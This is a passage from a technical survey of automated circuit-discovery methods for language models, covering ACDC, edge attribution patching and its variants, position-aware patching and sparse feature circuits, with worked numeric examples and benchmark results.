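### What ACDC recovered

In the greater-than task, a model must continue "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a two-digit number above 32. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) manually traces the circuit for this task in GPT-2 small, using path patching with corrupted prompts whose start year ends in 01. The performance measure is the total probability of the valid end years minus that of the invalid ones, which is 81.7% in the full model.

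In the circuit they found, seven attention heads read the start year and pass it to MLPs 8 to 11 at the last token. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the years above the start year, and MLP 11 gives more weight to roughly the first 50 of them. Because GPT-2's blocks are sequential, some edges stay within a layer, such as the one from head 9.1 to MLP 9. When only the circuit's paths received the clean prompt, the measure was still 72.7%.

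On this task, Conmy and colleagues report that ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. All 68 belong to the hand-made circuit, and they cover all five of its component types. But the hand-made circuit has 262 edges in total, so ACDC recovered only about a quarter of them.

The result also depends on the metric ACDC uses. Conmy and colleagues scored ACDC across a range of thresholds by how well it separates the edges of the hand-made circuit from the rest, where 1 is perfect and a random ranking gets 0.5. On greater-than, ACDC scored 0.85 with the KL divergence but only 0.46 with the probability difference, the metric used for the 68-edge result.

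On IOI, with a threshold of 0.0575, ACDC took eight minutes on one GPU and returned a graph with nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found. The graph did not include the negative name movers. A lower threshold of 0.00398 kept 443 of 32,923 edges, including edges of both negative heads, but that graph also has several heads that the hand-made circuit lacks, such as 9.2 and 11.11.

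When ACDC used the logit difference instead of the KL divergence, it found no negative heads at any threshold. Cutting an edge from a negative head raises the logit difference, which the deletion test counts as an improvement, so ACDC always removes the edge. The KL divergence registers a change whether the logit difference rises or falls.

Redundancy causes another failure. Conmy and colleagues built a one-layer toy model in which two heads form a logical OR, so either one is enough to produce the output. ACDC deleted the first head it tested and kept the other, as in the four-node example. It could delete any backup route in a real model in the same way.

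### One head with two jobs

The docstring task comes from a four-layer model that has attention heads but no MLPs. The prompt is a Python function with the arguments files, obj, state, size, shape and option, and a docstring that has already described state and size. The model should name shape next. Heimersheim and Janiak had traced this circuit by hand, and Conmy and colleagues compared their version with three ACDC runs:

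| Graph | Edges | KL divergence from the full model | Mean logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Hand-made circuit | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| ACDC with KL divergence, τ = 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| ACDC with logit difference, τ = 0.067 | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| ACDC with KL divergence, τ = 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |

The 34-edge graph closely resembles the hand-made one and also shows where head 1.0 belongs, which the manual analysis had not established. Despite this resemblance, neither small graph performs the task, since both have a negative logit difference, meaning that on average they give a wrong name a higher logit than the correct one.

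Head 1.4 shows a different problem. Heimersheim and Janiak looked at each head's output separately at every token and found that 1.4 does different jobs at two positions. Conmy and colleagues used one node per head for all tokens, because a separate node for each token would have made the search much slower. Their graph therefore merges the two jobs, and no threshold can separate them.

A merged node can also suggest a chain that doesn't exist. Suppose component X influences 1.4 only at token 10, and component Y uses only what 1.4 writes at token 20. Both edges are real, so the graph shows X → 1.4 → Y even if nothing from X reaches Y. Scoring edges separately at each token position avoids this.

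### Scoring every edge with one gradient

ACDC runs the model once for each edge it tests, which becomes too slow in larger models. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every edge from two forward passes and one backward pass. Neel Nanda first proposed this estimate, and *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) used it to search for circuits.

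A backward pass computes gradients, which give the rate at which the output measure changes as each internal number changes. The score of an edge from sender u to receiver v is

score(u → v) = (z′_u − z_u) · ∂L/∂(input of v)

Here z_u is the sender's output in the clean run, z′_u is its output in the corrupted run, and L is the output measure, such as the logit difference. The gradient comes from the clean run, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

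Suppose the sender's output has two entries, (2, 1) in the clean run and (0, 2) in the corrupted run. The difference is (−2, 1). If the gradient at v's input is (0.5, −0.25), the score is −2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.25) = −1.25, so patching this edge should lower the logit difference by about 1.25. At another receiver, with gradient (0.1, 0.2), the same sender scores −0.2 + 0.2 = 0. The two forward passes give the differences for all senders, and the backward pass gives the gradients for all receivers, so scoring each edge then takes only a dot product.

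Syed and colleagues then rank the edges by absolute score and keep the top k. Since EAP scores each edge in the intact model, the order of testing no longer matters, but redundancy still does. In the toy OR model that Conmy and colleagues built, a similar gradient method for nodes found neither of the two heads.

Neither ACDC nor EAP considers backward edges, because both choose from a list of edges that the architecture permits. ACDC could not test a backward edge, since an early component's input contains no term from a later component. EAP, however, needs the list to be correct, because its score multiplies two factors from different nodes, and the product is usually nonzero even if the sender runs after the receiver. EAP would therefore give plausible scores to any impossible pairs on the list. With a correct list, the remaining errors are missing edges and unnecessary forward edges.

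In 2023, Syed and colleagues found that EAP recovered hand-made circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks, even though its estimates were inaccurate. On the docstring model, EAP scores explained only 27% of the variance in the true patch effects and tended to be about twice as large as those effects. Syed and colleagues suggested using EAP to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest.

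EAP also fails with the KL divergence, the measure that Conmy and colleagues recommend. The clean run's divergence from itself is zero, which is the minimum, so the gradient there is zero and every edge scores zero.

### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

EAP extends the slope at the clean activation in a straight line to the corrupted one. This is inaccurate when the true curve is flat at the clean end and steep further on, as often happens in attention. With two tokens, the softmax gives the first a weight of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is how far its query-key score exceeds the other's. Suppose d is 8 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. The weight falls from 0.9997 to 0.5, a drop of about 0.5. But the slope at d = 8 is only 0.000335, so the linear estimate of the drop is 8 × 0.000335, or about 0.003. An edge that controls this attention therefore looks irrelevant, because the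 attention is saturated in the clean run.

A different error occurs when a component's effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the score by 3 directly and lowers it by 2.8 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.2. If the gradient overestimates the second effect by 7%, the estimated total is 0.004, which is fifty times too small. The component then appears to have almost no effect, even though a 7% error would hardly matter for either effect alone.

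Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, address both problems with a method called AtP*. For saturation, they recompute the attention weights with the patched query or key and use the gradient only for the rest of the model. This takes less compute than two extra forward passes. For cancellation, they repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output, and average the absolute scores. When the blocked layer is on the indirect route, the direct and indirect effects no longer fully cancel, so the component gets a nonzero score in some of the estimates. The correction for cancellation helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because the cancellations tend to differ from prompt to prompt.

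AtP* scores nodes, so it can identify which components matter but not which edges connect them. It helps narrow the search because on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron nodes, far too many to patch one by one. Kramár and colleagues individually patch only the highest-scoring nodes, which exposes false positives. To limit the risk of missed nodes, they patch random groups of the rest and calculate how large an undetected effect could still be.

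For edges, the more influential correction is EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, introduced. It keeps the difference in the sender's output but averages the gradient over several inputs between the corrupted prompt and the clean one:

score(u → v) = (z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σ ∂L/∂(input of v), with the gradient taken at x′ + (k/m)(x − x′) for k = 1, …, m

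Here x and x′ are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts. A vector can lie halfway between the embeddings of "Mary" and "Sally", even though no sentence lies halfway between the two names.

In the saturation example, suppose the blending moves d in equal steps. With m = 5, the method takes the slope at d = 1.6, 3.2, 4.8, 6.4 and 8. The average slope is 0.0375, so the estimated drop is 8 × 0.0375 = 0.3. This is still below the true drop of 0.5, but the edge no longer looks irrelevant. Blended inputs also make the KL divergence usable, because its gradient is zero only at the clean end. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov chose m = 5, so the gradient step takes about five times as much computation as in plain EAP.

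They tested the resulting circuits on six tasks in GPT-2 small, measuring faithfulness, which is 1 when the circuit alone matches the full model. EAP-IG equalled or beat EAP on all six. The gap was widest in subject-verb agreement and in naming a word's category. In subject-verb agreement, EAP gave a low score to the edge from the embeddings to MLP 0, which the circuit needs. It also selected many heads with no incoming edges. The clean-up step removes such heads because they receive only corrupted input, and it left no edges in EAP's graphs of 100 and 200 edges.

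On IOI, measured by logit difference, EAP and EAP-IG both levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits from real patching quickly passed 0.8. EAP-IG's advantage over EAP came from a better choice among roughly the top 50 edges, as its individual estimates were not consistently closer to the true patch effects. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov also warn against judging a circuit by its overlap with a hand-made one, since EAP's circuits overlapped heavily even when they failed to reproduce the behaviour.

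### The usual choice in 2025 and 2026

EAP-IG is now the usual way to build graphs of heads and MLPs. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) uses it for all its circuits, and *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) uses it with the same five steps. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), which uses circuits to edit a model's knowledge, uses it instead of plain EAP because saturation can cause plain EAP to produce "broken" circuits with key nodes missing. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) applies it with the KL divergence to models trained for step-by-step reasoning.

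Benchmark results support the choice, though not by a wide margin over every alternative. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, found that gradient attribution (which includes EAP and EAP-IG) and mask optimisation locate circuits best. Mask optimisation gives each edge or node an adjustable weight and trains the weights to remove as much of the graph as possible without changing the output. According to Barez and colleagues, mask methods usually find sparser circuits, but the training adds randomness and depends on settings such as the learning rate.

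The two families also work together. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, used EAP-IG scores as the starting point for edge pruning, a slower mask method, and got more precise circuits. Their best results came from combining several methods, including this one. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that such combinations did well across the competition, as did filtering out components with unstable contributions.

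*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replaces the gradient in both EAP and EAP-IG with RelP, a modified backward pass. On Llama 3.1 models, RelP had the best score on three of the benchmark's five tasks and the second best on the other two.

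## Adding token positions: separate edges for each position

ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG usually give each edge a single score for the whole prompt, so the docstring graph merged the two jobs of head 1.4. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) extended EAP to score every edge separately at each token. Its method, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), also adds edges from one token to another.

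Researchers who trace circuits by hand often keep tokens separate, as Wang and colleagues did for IOI. They usually decide which tokens a head connects by looking at where it attends. Haklay and colleagues object that this is slow and open to bias, and that a high attention weight may have no causal effect on the output. A year earlier, *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) had taken a step toward automation in a language model without attention. It leaves out EAP's sum over tokens, so every edge keeps a score for each position.

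### What goes wrong when scores are added up

Adding an edge's scores over all tokens can cause two errors. In this invented example, three edges have scores at four tokens:

| Edge | Scores at tokens 1 to 4 | Sum | Sum of absolute scores | Largest absolute score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, −4, 0, 0 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| B | 0, 3, 0, 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Edge A has the strongest effects of the three, but they have opposite signs and cancel, so the plain sum ranks it last. Edge C ranks above edge B because its weak effects at every token add up to more than B's strong effect at one token. Haklay and colleagues call the first error cancellation and the second overestimation. Cancellation leaves edges that matter out of the circuit, and overestimation adds edges that matter little at any one token.

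They measured both on IOI in GPT-2 small by ranking the edges under different rules and comparing the top of each list. To measure cancellation, they compared the plain sum over tokens with the sum of absolute scores. To measure overestimation, they compared the sum of absolute scores with the largest absolute score. As a control, they applied the same rule to three different subsets of the prompts to see how much the list changes by chance.

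| Share of edges compared | Cancellation: lists differ by | Control | Overestimation: lists differ by | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% | 17.5% | 3.6% |
| Top 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% | 14.6% | 2.1% |
| Top 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% | 12.4% | 2.2% |

The choice of rule therefore changes about one in six of the top edges, more than four times as many as changing the prompts does. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, which scored edges token by token in five models in 2026, also warns that signed scores can cancel each other out.

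These figures show that the rules give different results, but not which rule gives the better circuit. The term "overestimation" also implies that an edge with many weak effects matters less than an edge with one strong effect. This need not be true, since weak effects at eight tokens can add up to a large one. A graph with separate positions removes the need to choose a rule, because it can include edge A at tokens 1 and 2, edge B at token 2, and edge C at any token where its effect is large enough to justify including it.

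### Edges between tokens

When both ends of an edge are at the same token, PEAP uses the ordinary EAP score: the change in the sender's output multiplied by the gradient at the receiver's input. This doesn't cover information that moves between tokens, because the move happens inside an attention head. To score it, Haklay and colleagues start from the formula for what a head writes at token t:

z_t = W_O Σ a_ts v_s, summed over tokens s ≤ t

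a_ts = softmax over s of (q_t · k_s / √d)

Here q_t is the query from token t, k_s and v_s are the key and value from token s, d is the length of the query and key vectors, and W_O is the head's output matrix. The weight a_ts is the attention from token t to token s. The causal mask stops the sum at t, so a later token cannot be the source of an edge into token t.

For each earlier token s, PEAP creates three edges into the head at token t:

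- For the value edge, it replaces v_s with its value from the corrupted run and leaves the attention weights alone.
- For the key edge, it replaces k_s and recomputes the weights.
- For the query edge, it uses the corrupted query from token t, but only when matching it against k_s, and recomputes the weights.

Each replacement gives a new head output z*_t. The score of the edge is

(z*_t − z_t) · ∂L/∂z_t

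where L is again the output measure.

Take an invented head at token 3 whose queries, keys and values are single numbers, with d = 1 and W_O = 1. In the clean run, the query is 1, the keys of the three tokens are 0.69, 0 and 0, and their values are 12, 0 and 12. Since e^0.69 is about 2 and e^0 is 1, the weights are 2/4, 1/4 and 1/4. The head's output is 6 + 0 + 3 = 9. In the corrupted run, token 1 has a value of 4 and a key of 0, and token 3 has a query of 2. The gradient at the head's output is 0.5. The three edges from token 1 to token 3 then get these scores:

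| Replaced | Weights on tokens 1, 2, 3 | Head output | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 9 | | |
| Value of token 1 (12 → 4) | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 5 | −4 | −2 |
| Key of token 1 (0.69 → 0) | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 8 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Query of token 3, against token 1 only (1 → 2) | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 10 | +1 | +0.5 |

The value edge is the strongest, so the information the head copies from token 1 matters more here than the key that attracts its attention. The query edge has the opposite sign because the corrupted query makes the head attend more to token 1.

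To handle saturated attention, PEAP recomputes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for what happens after the head, as Kramár and colleagues did. It does this only for edges between tokens. An edge from an earlier component to a head's query or key at the same token still gets the plain EAP score, so saturation can still hide it.

Each new edge connects a head at token s to the same head at a later token t. These edges within a layer are possible because the node at token s represents the head's key and value at that token as well as its output, and the head at token t uses that key and value. They would be impossible in a graph of residual states. Because all of the new edges run to later tokens, the graph still has no loops.

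A path through these nodes can still be misleading, even when each edge is real. Suppose the graph has edges from token 2 to token 5 and from token 5 to token 9, all within one head. Token 2 cannot influence token 9 through token 5 within that layer, because the head computes its key and value at token 5 before it adds anything to the residual stream there. Likewise, a component that affects only the head's query at token 5 cannot affect what the head moves from token 5 to token 9. A reader therefore has to check that each edge affects an input that the next edge uses.

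Separate positions also make the graph much larger. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the graph has about 593,000 edges on average, 18 times as many as the graph that ACDC searched. In Llama-3-8B, an open Meta model with 8 billion parameters, it has about 25.7 million edges.

After scoring the edges, Haklay and colleagues build the circuit backward from the logits at the last token. At each step, they add the edge with the highest absolute score among those that lead into a node already in the circuit. When the circuit reaches the target size, they remove every node that has no path from an input embedding. Just taking the top-scoring edges would often leave pieces that don't connect the input to the output.

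### Pooling prompts of different lengths

A single prompt pair gives a noisy graph, so researchers average edge scores over hundreds of pairs. This is easy if all prompts have the same number of tokens and each position has the same role in every prompt, as in the greater-than task. In most datasets, however, token 7 may be a name in one prompt and a verb in the next.

Haklay and colleagues solve this with a schema, a list of roles that divides every prompt into spans of consecutive tokens. The role Subject, for example, could cover the single token "war" in "The war lasted from 1453 to 14" and the longer "Black Plague" in another prompt. The circuit then has one position per span, and the score of an edge between two spans is the sum of the scores of the token-level edges between them, averaged over the prompts.

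Suppose the edge from Subject to the last token scores 2 in the first prompt. In the second, its two token-level edges score 3 and −1, which also add up to 2, so the average is 2. Positive and negative scores can still cancel on a smaller scale, because the method adds signed scores within a span and averages signed scores over prompts. Kramár and colleagues take absolute values before averaging over prompts to avoid cancellation between prompts.

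To test the circuit on a prompt, the researchers replace each span-level edge with all the token-level edges it stands for. The same circuit therefore has more edges in a prompt with longer spans, and the researchers report its average size.

The spans must come in the same order in every prompt, or some edges would point backward. IOI prompts come in two orders. In a sentence about John's gift, the indirect object comes before the first mention of the subject if the sentence begins "When Mary and John", and after it if the sentence begins "When John and Mary". The causal mask allows an edge from the indirect object to the first "John" only in the first case. If one schema covered both orders, the averaged graph would contain an edge that is impossible in half the prompts.

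Haklay and colleagues therefore split IOI into two datasets, each with its own schema. Putting both names into one span would have kept the prompts together, but it would have mixed the signals from two names that the model has to tell apart to do the task.

Writing a schema by hand takes knowledge of both the task and the model, so a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was also used to write one. Claude was given three groups of five prompts, wrote a schema for each group, and merged the three into one. It then assigned each prompt's tokens to the schema's spans. A program checked that every token belonged to exactly one span and that the spans were in the right order. If more than a fifth of the 15 prompts failed, Claude started again.

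In a second version, Claude also received a mask that marked the tokens with the most influence on the studied model's output, measured by multiplying each token's embedding by its gradient. Claude was told to give a token its own span if the mask marked it in many prompts. The mask gives the schema some information about how the model processes the text, which grammar and meaning alone can't provide.

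The procedure was somewhat unreliable. In three attempts at one IOI dataset, Claude validly divided 48% to 92% of the prompts, and its divisions agreed with a human's on 82% to 100% of the spans. The researchers used the best attempt for each task. GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, two other models from 2024, did not reach the required share of valid prompts.

### Circuit size and faithfulness on three tasks

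Haklay and colleagues used 500 prompts to find each circuit and another 500 to test it. They measured faithfulness in two ways. Soft faithfulness is the circuit's score on the task divided by the full model's. Hard faithfulness is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the model rank the same next token first. They prefer the hard measure because it compares the tokens the two would output.

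In all the tests, circuits with separate positions scored high on hard faithfulness with far fewer edges than circuits without them. On the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, they had several orders of magnitude fewer edges at similar faithfulness. Part of this difference comes from the comparison itself, because a circuit that ignores positions has to include an edge at every token even if it matters at only one. But having fewer edges to explain is also the practical argument for PEAP, since it makes the circuit easier to understand.

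On greater-than, the human schema and the one Claude wrote with the mask separated the first two digits of the start year from the last two. Without the mask, Claude put all four digits in one span, and the resulting circuits were less faithful at small sizes but more faithful at large ones. The task depends on comparing the last two digits, so merging them with the century hides the most important distinction. Llama-3-8B could not be tested on this task because it splits a year into a three-digit token and a one-digit token, and it got none of the prompts right.

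On IOI in GPT-2 small, circuits from Claude's schemas were about as faithful as those from the human schema. In Llama-3-8B, they were slightly more faithful in the main test. Haklay and colleagues suggest that the human schema, which they extended from Wang and colleagues' work on GPT-2 small, may not suit the larger model. But they found no significant difference between the schemas in Llama-3-8B over the repeated attempts, so the small difference in the main test may not be real.

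The third task comes from Winobias, a test of gender bias in how models interpret pronouns. In one prompt, a doctor offers apples to a nurse "because she had too many of them", and the model has to say whom "she" refers to. The right answer is the doctor, but Llama-3-8B gave the stereotyped answer on 65% of such prompts. The researchers kept only those prompts to find the components behind the biased answer. They replaced the activations outside the circuit with averages over several kinds of prompts, because any single corrupted prompt would have isolated only part of the computation.

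Here, too, separating positions gave smaller circuits, and the mask made Claude's schemas comparable to the human one. But faithfulness did not rise steadily as the researchers added edges. Soft faithfulness first fell sharply, and at that stage the circuits often gave the correct answer, even though the full model gave the biased answer on every one of these prompts. Larger circuits gave the biased answer again. The effect was stronger with separate positions.

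Haklay and colleagues suggest that some components push toward both answers at once, but they did not examine the components in any of their circuits. Their tests therefore show that separating edges by position makes circuits smaller, but not whether a positional graph more accurately describes how the model reaches its answer. A small circuit on Winobias could easily mislead someone who took it to be the mechanism of the bias.

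The tests also provide little evidence about ordinary text. The prompts vary in length, but all come from templates, 15 for IOI and 33 pairs for Winobias, so a common list of roles was always available. Nobody has established general principles for choosing the spans, and a different schema gives a different graph. PEAP also has EAP's problem with redundancy, because it still scores one edge at a time in the intact model.

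### Larger models without schemas

In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) applied PEAP to five open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They wanted to know why a model that grades text can contradict itself when the answer format changes. Gemma-3-12B, for example, rated the similarity of two sentences 3 out of 5 but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. They matched the clean and corrupted prompts in token length instead of using schemas.

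They also simplified the edges between tokens by keeping only the value edge, which they score as the product of the attention weight, the change in the value, and the gradient. In the three-token example, this gives 1/2 × (−8) × 0.5 = −2, the same as before, because the head's output is a weighted sum of the values. Without the key and query edges, however, the graph can show what a head moved between tokens but not why it attended there.

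On a task about grammatical acceptability, the graph of Gemma-3-12B had about 1.46 million candidate edges. Feldhus and colleagues compared the circuit for ratings with the circuit for yes-or-no answers. Of the 17 attention heads they analysed, three belonged to both circuits, nine only to the rating circuit and five only to the yes-or-no circuit. They conclude that the model computes a single judgement in its middle and late layers, and that the inconsistency between ratings and yes-or-no answers arises when separate heads convert this judgement into the requested format.

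To test the circuits, they ran the corrupted prompt and restored the highest-scoring edges to their clean values. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 edges recovered nearly all of the difference in rating, while restoring random edges recovered almost nothing. For Gemma-3-12B, recovery stayed near zero on two tasks: judging how helpful a response is and rating the sentiment of reviews.

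This test is easier to pass than running a circuit alone. In Gemma-3-27B, five edges were enough on the helpfulness task, which Feldhus and colleagues attribute to a few edges in deep layers. The clean values at that depth may already contain the finished judgement, in which case restoring them brings back the rating without showing how the model reached it. A high score with five edges is therefore weak evidence that the graph includes the earlier steps.

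Researchers still use PEAP less than the methods it extends. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, lists PEAP as a research algorithm and EAP, EAP-IG and ACDC as stable.

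## Graphs of sparse features in the residual stream

Giving each token its own node separates what a component does at different positions. But the residual state at a single token can carry several unrelated kinds of information, and a graph with one node for the whole state can't show which kind an edge carries. Since 2023, researchers have also drawn graphs with much smaller nodes, found with sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

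An SAE is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few active features out of thousands. For a residual state x, it gives

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each v is a fixed direction that the SAE learns in training, and each f is a non-negative coefficient that gives how active that feature is. The vector b is constant, and ε is the error, the part of x that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Training penalises both the error and the sum of the coefficients, so most coefficients end up at zero. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained SAEs on Pythia-70M with 64 features for every number in the vector, or 32,768 per SAE. In the residual stream, an average of 54 to 108 features are active per token, depending on the layer.

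Researchers label a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active, such as words inside parentheses. To ablate it, they subtract its term from the residual state and let the forward pass continue. Each active feature belongs to one layer and one token, so the forward order applies to features as it does to whole residual states.

### Four graphs for "Copyright (C"

*Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small’s Residual Stream*, a forum study from 2024, builds its graphs by direct ablation. The author placed an SAE at every layer of GPT-2 small and used this procedure:

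1. Run the prompt and save the features at every layer.
2. Set one feature at one layer to zero, leaving the SAE's error in place.
3. Run the next layer and record how much each of its features changes.
4. Repeat for the other features, then keep only the strongest edges that join into chains.

Step 3 measures each effect at the next layer, so every edge points forward and none connects features in the same layer. However, the code zeroes a feature at every token at once, so an edge doesn't show which token the influence came from.

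For the prompt "Copyright (C", GPT-2 small gives ")" a probability of 82.3%. The procedure produced four separate graphs for the last token. The author interpreted one as dealing with parentheses, two with words that start with C, and one with acronyms. None reaches back to the embeddings, and the author suspects that attention layers write these features into the stream. The graphs are not fully separate in function, since two features in layer 11 are strongly promoted in one of the C-word graphs and strongly suppressed in the acronym graph.

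To test the labels, the author ablated each graph's features on a new prompt that should require them. As a control, they ablated the same number of features at the same layers, always using feature 0. The drops below are in percentage points.

| Features ablated | New prompt | Top token | Drop | Drop with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parentheses | "In a Lisp dialect, every expression begins with ( and ends with" | ")", 42.2% | 42.2 | 3.0 |
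| C-words, first graph | "According to a new report from C" | "NET", 14.9% | 14.9 | 14.8 |
| C-words, second graph | "According to a new report from C" | "NET", 14.9% | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| Acronyms | "Foreign Direct Investment (F" | "DI", 99.9% | 80.7 | 1.5 |

Removing the parenthesis features had a clearly larger effect than removing their control features. The probability of ")" fell to zero, and that of "(" rose by 32.6 percentage points. Removing the acronym features also had a far larger effect than their control. For the C-words, however, removing the control features eliminated "NET" just as thoroughly. The first C-word graph still differs from its control in what replaced "NET". Full stops and commas gained the most, as if the model no longer treated "C" as the start of a word. For the second graph, other word endings gained in both cases. The control is also weak, since the author matched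 the number of features but not how active they were.

The graphs failed two further tests. When the author ablated every feature except those in a graph, the output became meaningless. The author concluded that the graphs cannot be complete circuits, which was the strongest claim about them. Ablating the graphs' features also had small, apparently random effects on hundreds of snippets of ordinary web text, where those features should have been irrelevant. One reader suggested that this happens because the directions of different features overlap slightly, so removing one disturbs others.

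Keeping only the strongest edges may explain part of the first failure. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) applies the same kind of ablation to a model trained on single-cell data. It tests 4,065 features at one layer, measures the effects at three later layers, and finds 1,393,850 edges above the threshold, or about 343 per feature. A language model may differ, but a graph with a few dozen edges probably leaves out most of the influence between features.

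### Edge weights in sparse feature circuits

Ablating features one by one is slow, so Marks and colleagues estimate the effects with gradients. They also use more kinds of node, with separate SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of every layer. The SAEs' reconstruction errors are also nodes, because they account for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations and the model uses the information in them.

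Marks and colleagues first score every node by its estimated patch effect, averaging the gradient over ten steps between the clean and corrupted values. They discard the nodes below a threshold and then score the edges between the rest. For an edge into or out of an attention or MLP node, the weight is

weight(u → d) = ∂L/∂d · ∂d/∂u · (u′ − u)

Here u is the upstream node's clean value, u′ is its corrupted value, d is the downstream node, and L is the output measure. Read from right to left, the formula converts the change in u into a change in d, then into a change in the output.

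The middle factor, ∂d/∂u, which EAP's score lacks, enforces the order of computation. If d is computed before u, or is at an earlier token, this factor is exactly zero, so the weight is also zero.

Edges between residual features in neighbouring layers need a correction. A feature at layer 2 can influence one at layer 3 by staying in the residual stream, but also through the attention and MLP nodes in between. The plain slope ∂d/∂u includes all of these routes. The graph already has edges for the routes through attention and the MLP, so an uncorrected residual edge would count them a second time. Marks and colleagues subtract them:

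weight(u → d) = ∂L/∂d · (∂d/∂u − Σ ∂d/∂n · ∂n/∂u) · (u′ − u), summed over the nodes n between u and d

The slopes that they multiply together are called Jacobians when the nodes are vectors.

In this invented example, u falls from 3 in the clean run to 1 in the corrupted run, a change of −2. Each unit of d adds 2 to the output measure. One MLP feature and one attention feature lie between u and d:

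| Route from u to d | Slope | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Through the MLP feature | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | 2 × 0.3 × (−2) = −1.2 |
| Through the attention feature | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 | 2 × 0.1 × (−2) = −0.4 |
| Along the residual stream only | 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.5 | 2 × 0.5 × (−2) = −2.0 |
| All routes together | 0.9 | 2 × 0.9 × (−2) = −3.6 |

A backward pass gives the total slope of 0.9, so without the correction the residual edge would get a weight of −3.6. Adding the two indirect routes would bring the total to −5.2, although u changes the output by only −3.6 through d. With the correction, the edge gets −2.0, and the three routes add up to −3.6.

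This subtraction works when each route passes through only one intermediate node, as in Pythia's parallel blocks. In a sequential block, a route can pass through attention and then the MLP, and the sum may subtract it twice. In the published version, Marks and colleagues (2025) instead compute ∂d/∂u while holding all intermediate nodes constant. This is simpler, gives 0.5 directly in the example, and also works for sequential blocks. They also add results for Gemma 2 2B, which has sequential blocks.

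### How small and how complete the circuits are

Marks and colleagues tested the method on subject-verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model has to continue with "does" and ignore the plural "managers". They ran each circuit with every other node set to its average value and measured its faithfulness. On this scale, 0 is the score with all nodes averaged and 1 is the full model's score. Feature circuits scored above 0.5 with about 100 nodes in Pythia-70M and 500 in Gemma 2 2B. Neuron circuits needed about 1,500 and 50,000 nodes, respectively, to reach 0.5.

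Several choices make these circuits look smaller or more complete than they are. An error node counts as one node even though it is an entire vector, and removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely damaged performance. The faithfulness test also leaves out the first third of the circuit, because early nodes tend to respond to particular words and the test sentences use different words from the sentences Marks and colleagues used to find the circuit.

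The comparison with neurons depends on what counts as a neuron. Marks and colleagues used the entries of each component's output vector. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* instead uses the activations inside the MLP, before its final matrix mixes them. On the same agreement tasks in Llama 3.1 8B, its circuits were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs. With RelP as the scoring method, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness, and circuits of SAE features were no longer smaller than circuits of neurons.

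SAE features may still be easier to interpret. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, machine learning researchers gave the features in the agreement circuits an average interpretability score of 62 out of 100, compared with 30 for output neurons. They did not rate the neurons inside the MLP.

Even with readable features, a circuit small enough to label by hand explains only part of the behaviour. For agreement across a relative clause, Marks and colleagues chose circuits with 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma, each with a faithfulness of 0.21. In both models, some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others detect the end of the relative clause, where attention brings in the subject's number. Gemma also has features that stay active through a whole noun phrase and track its number. The circuits for sentences with a prepositional phrase, such as "The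 secretaries near the cars", share more than 85% of their features with the relative-clause circuits, which suggests that each model handles the two structures similarly.

### Removing gender from a classifier

Marks and colleagues also used feature circuits to edit a model. They trained a classifier on top of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman. On balanced data, the classifier's answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and the profession only 61.9% of the time.

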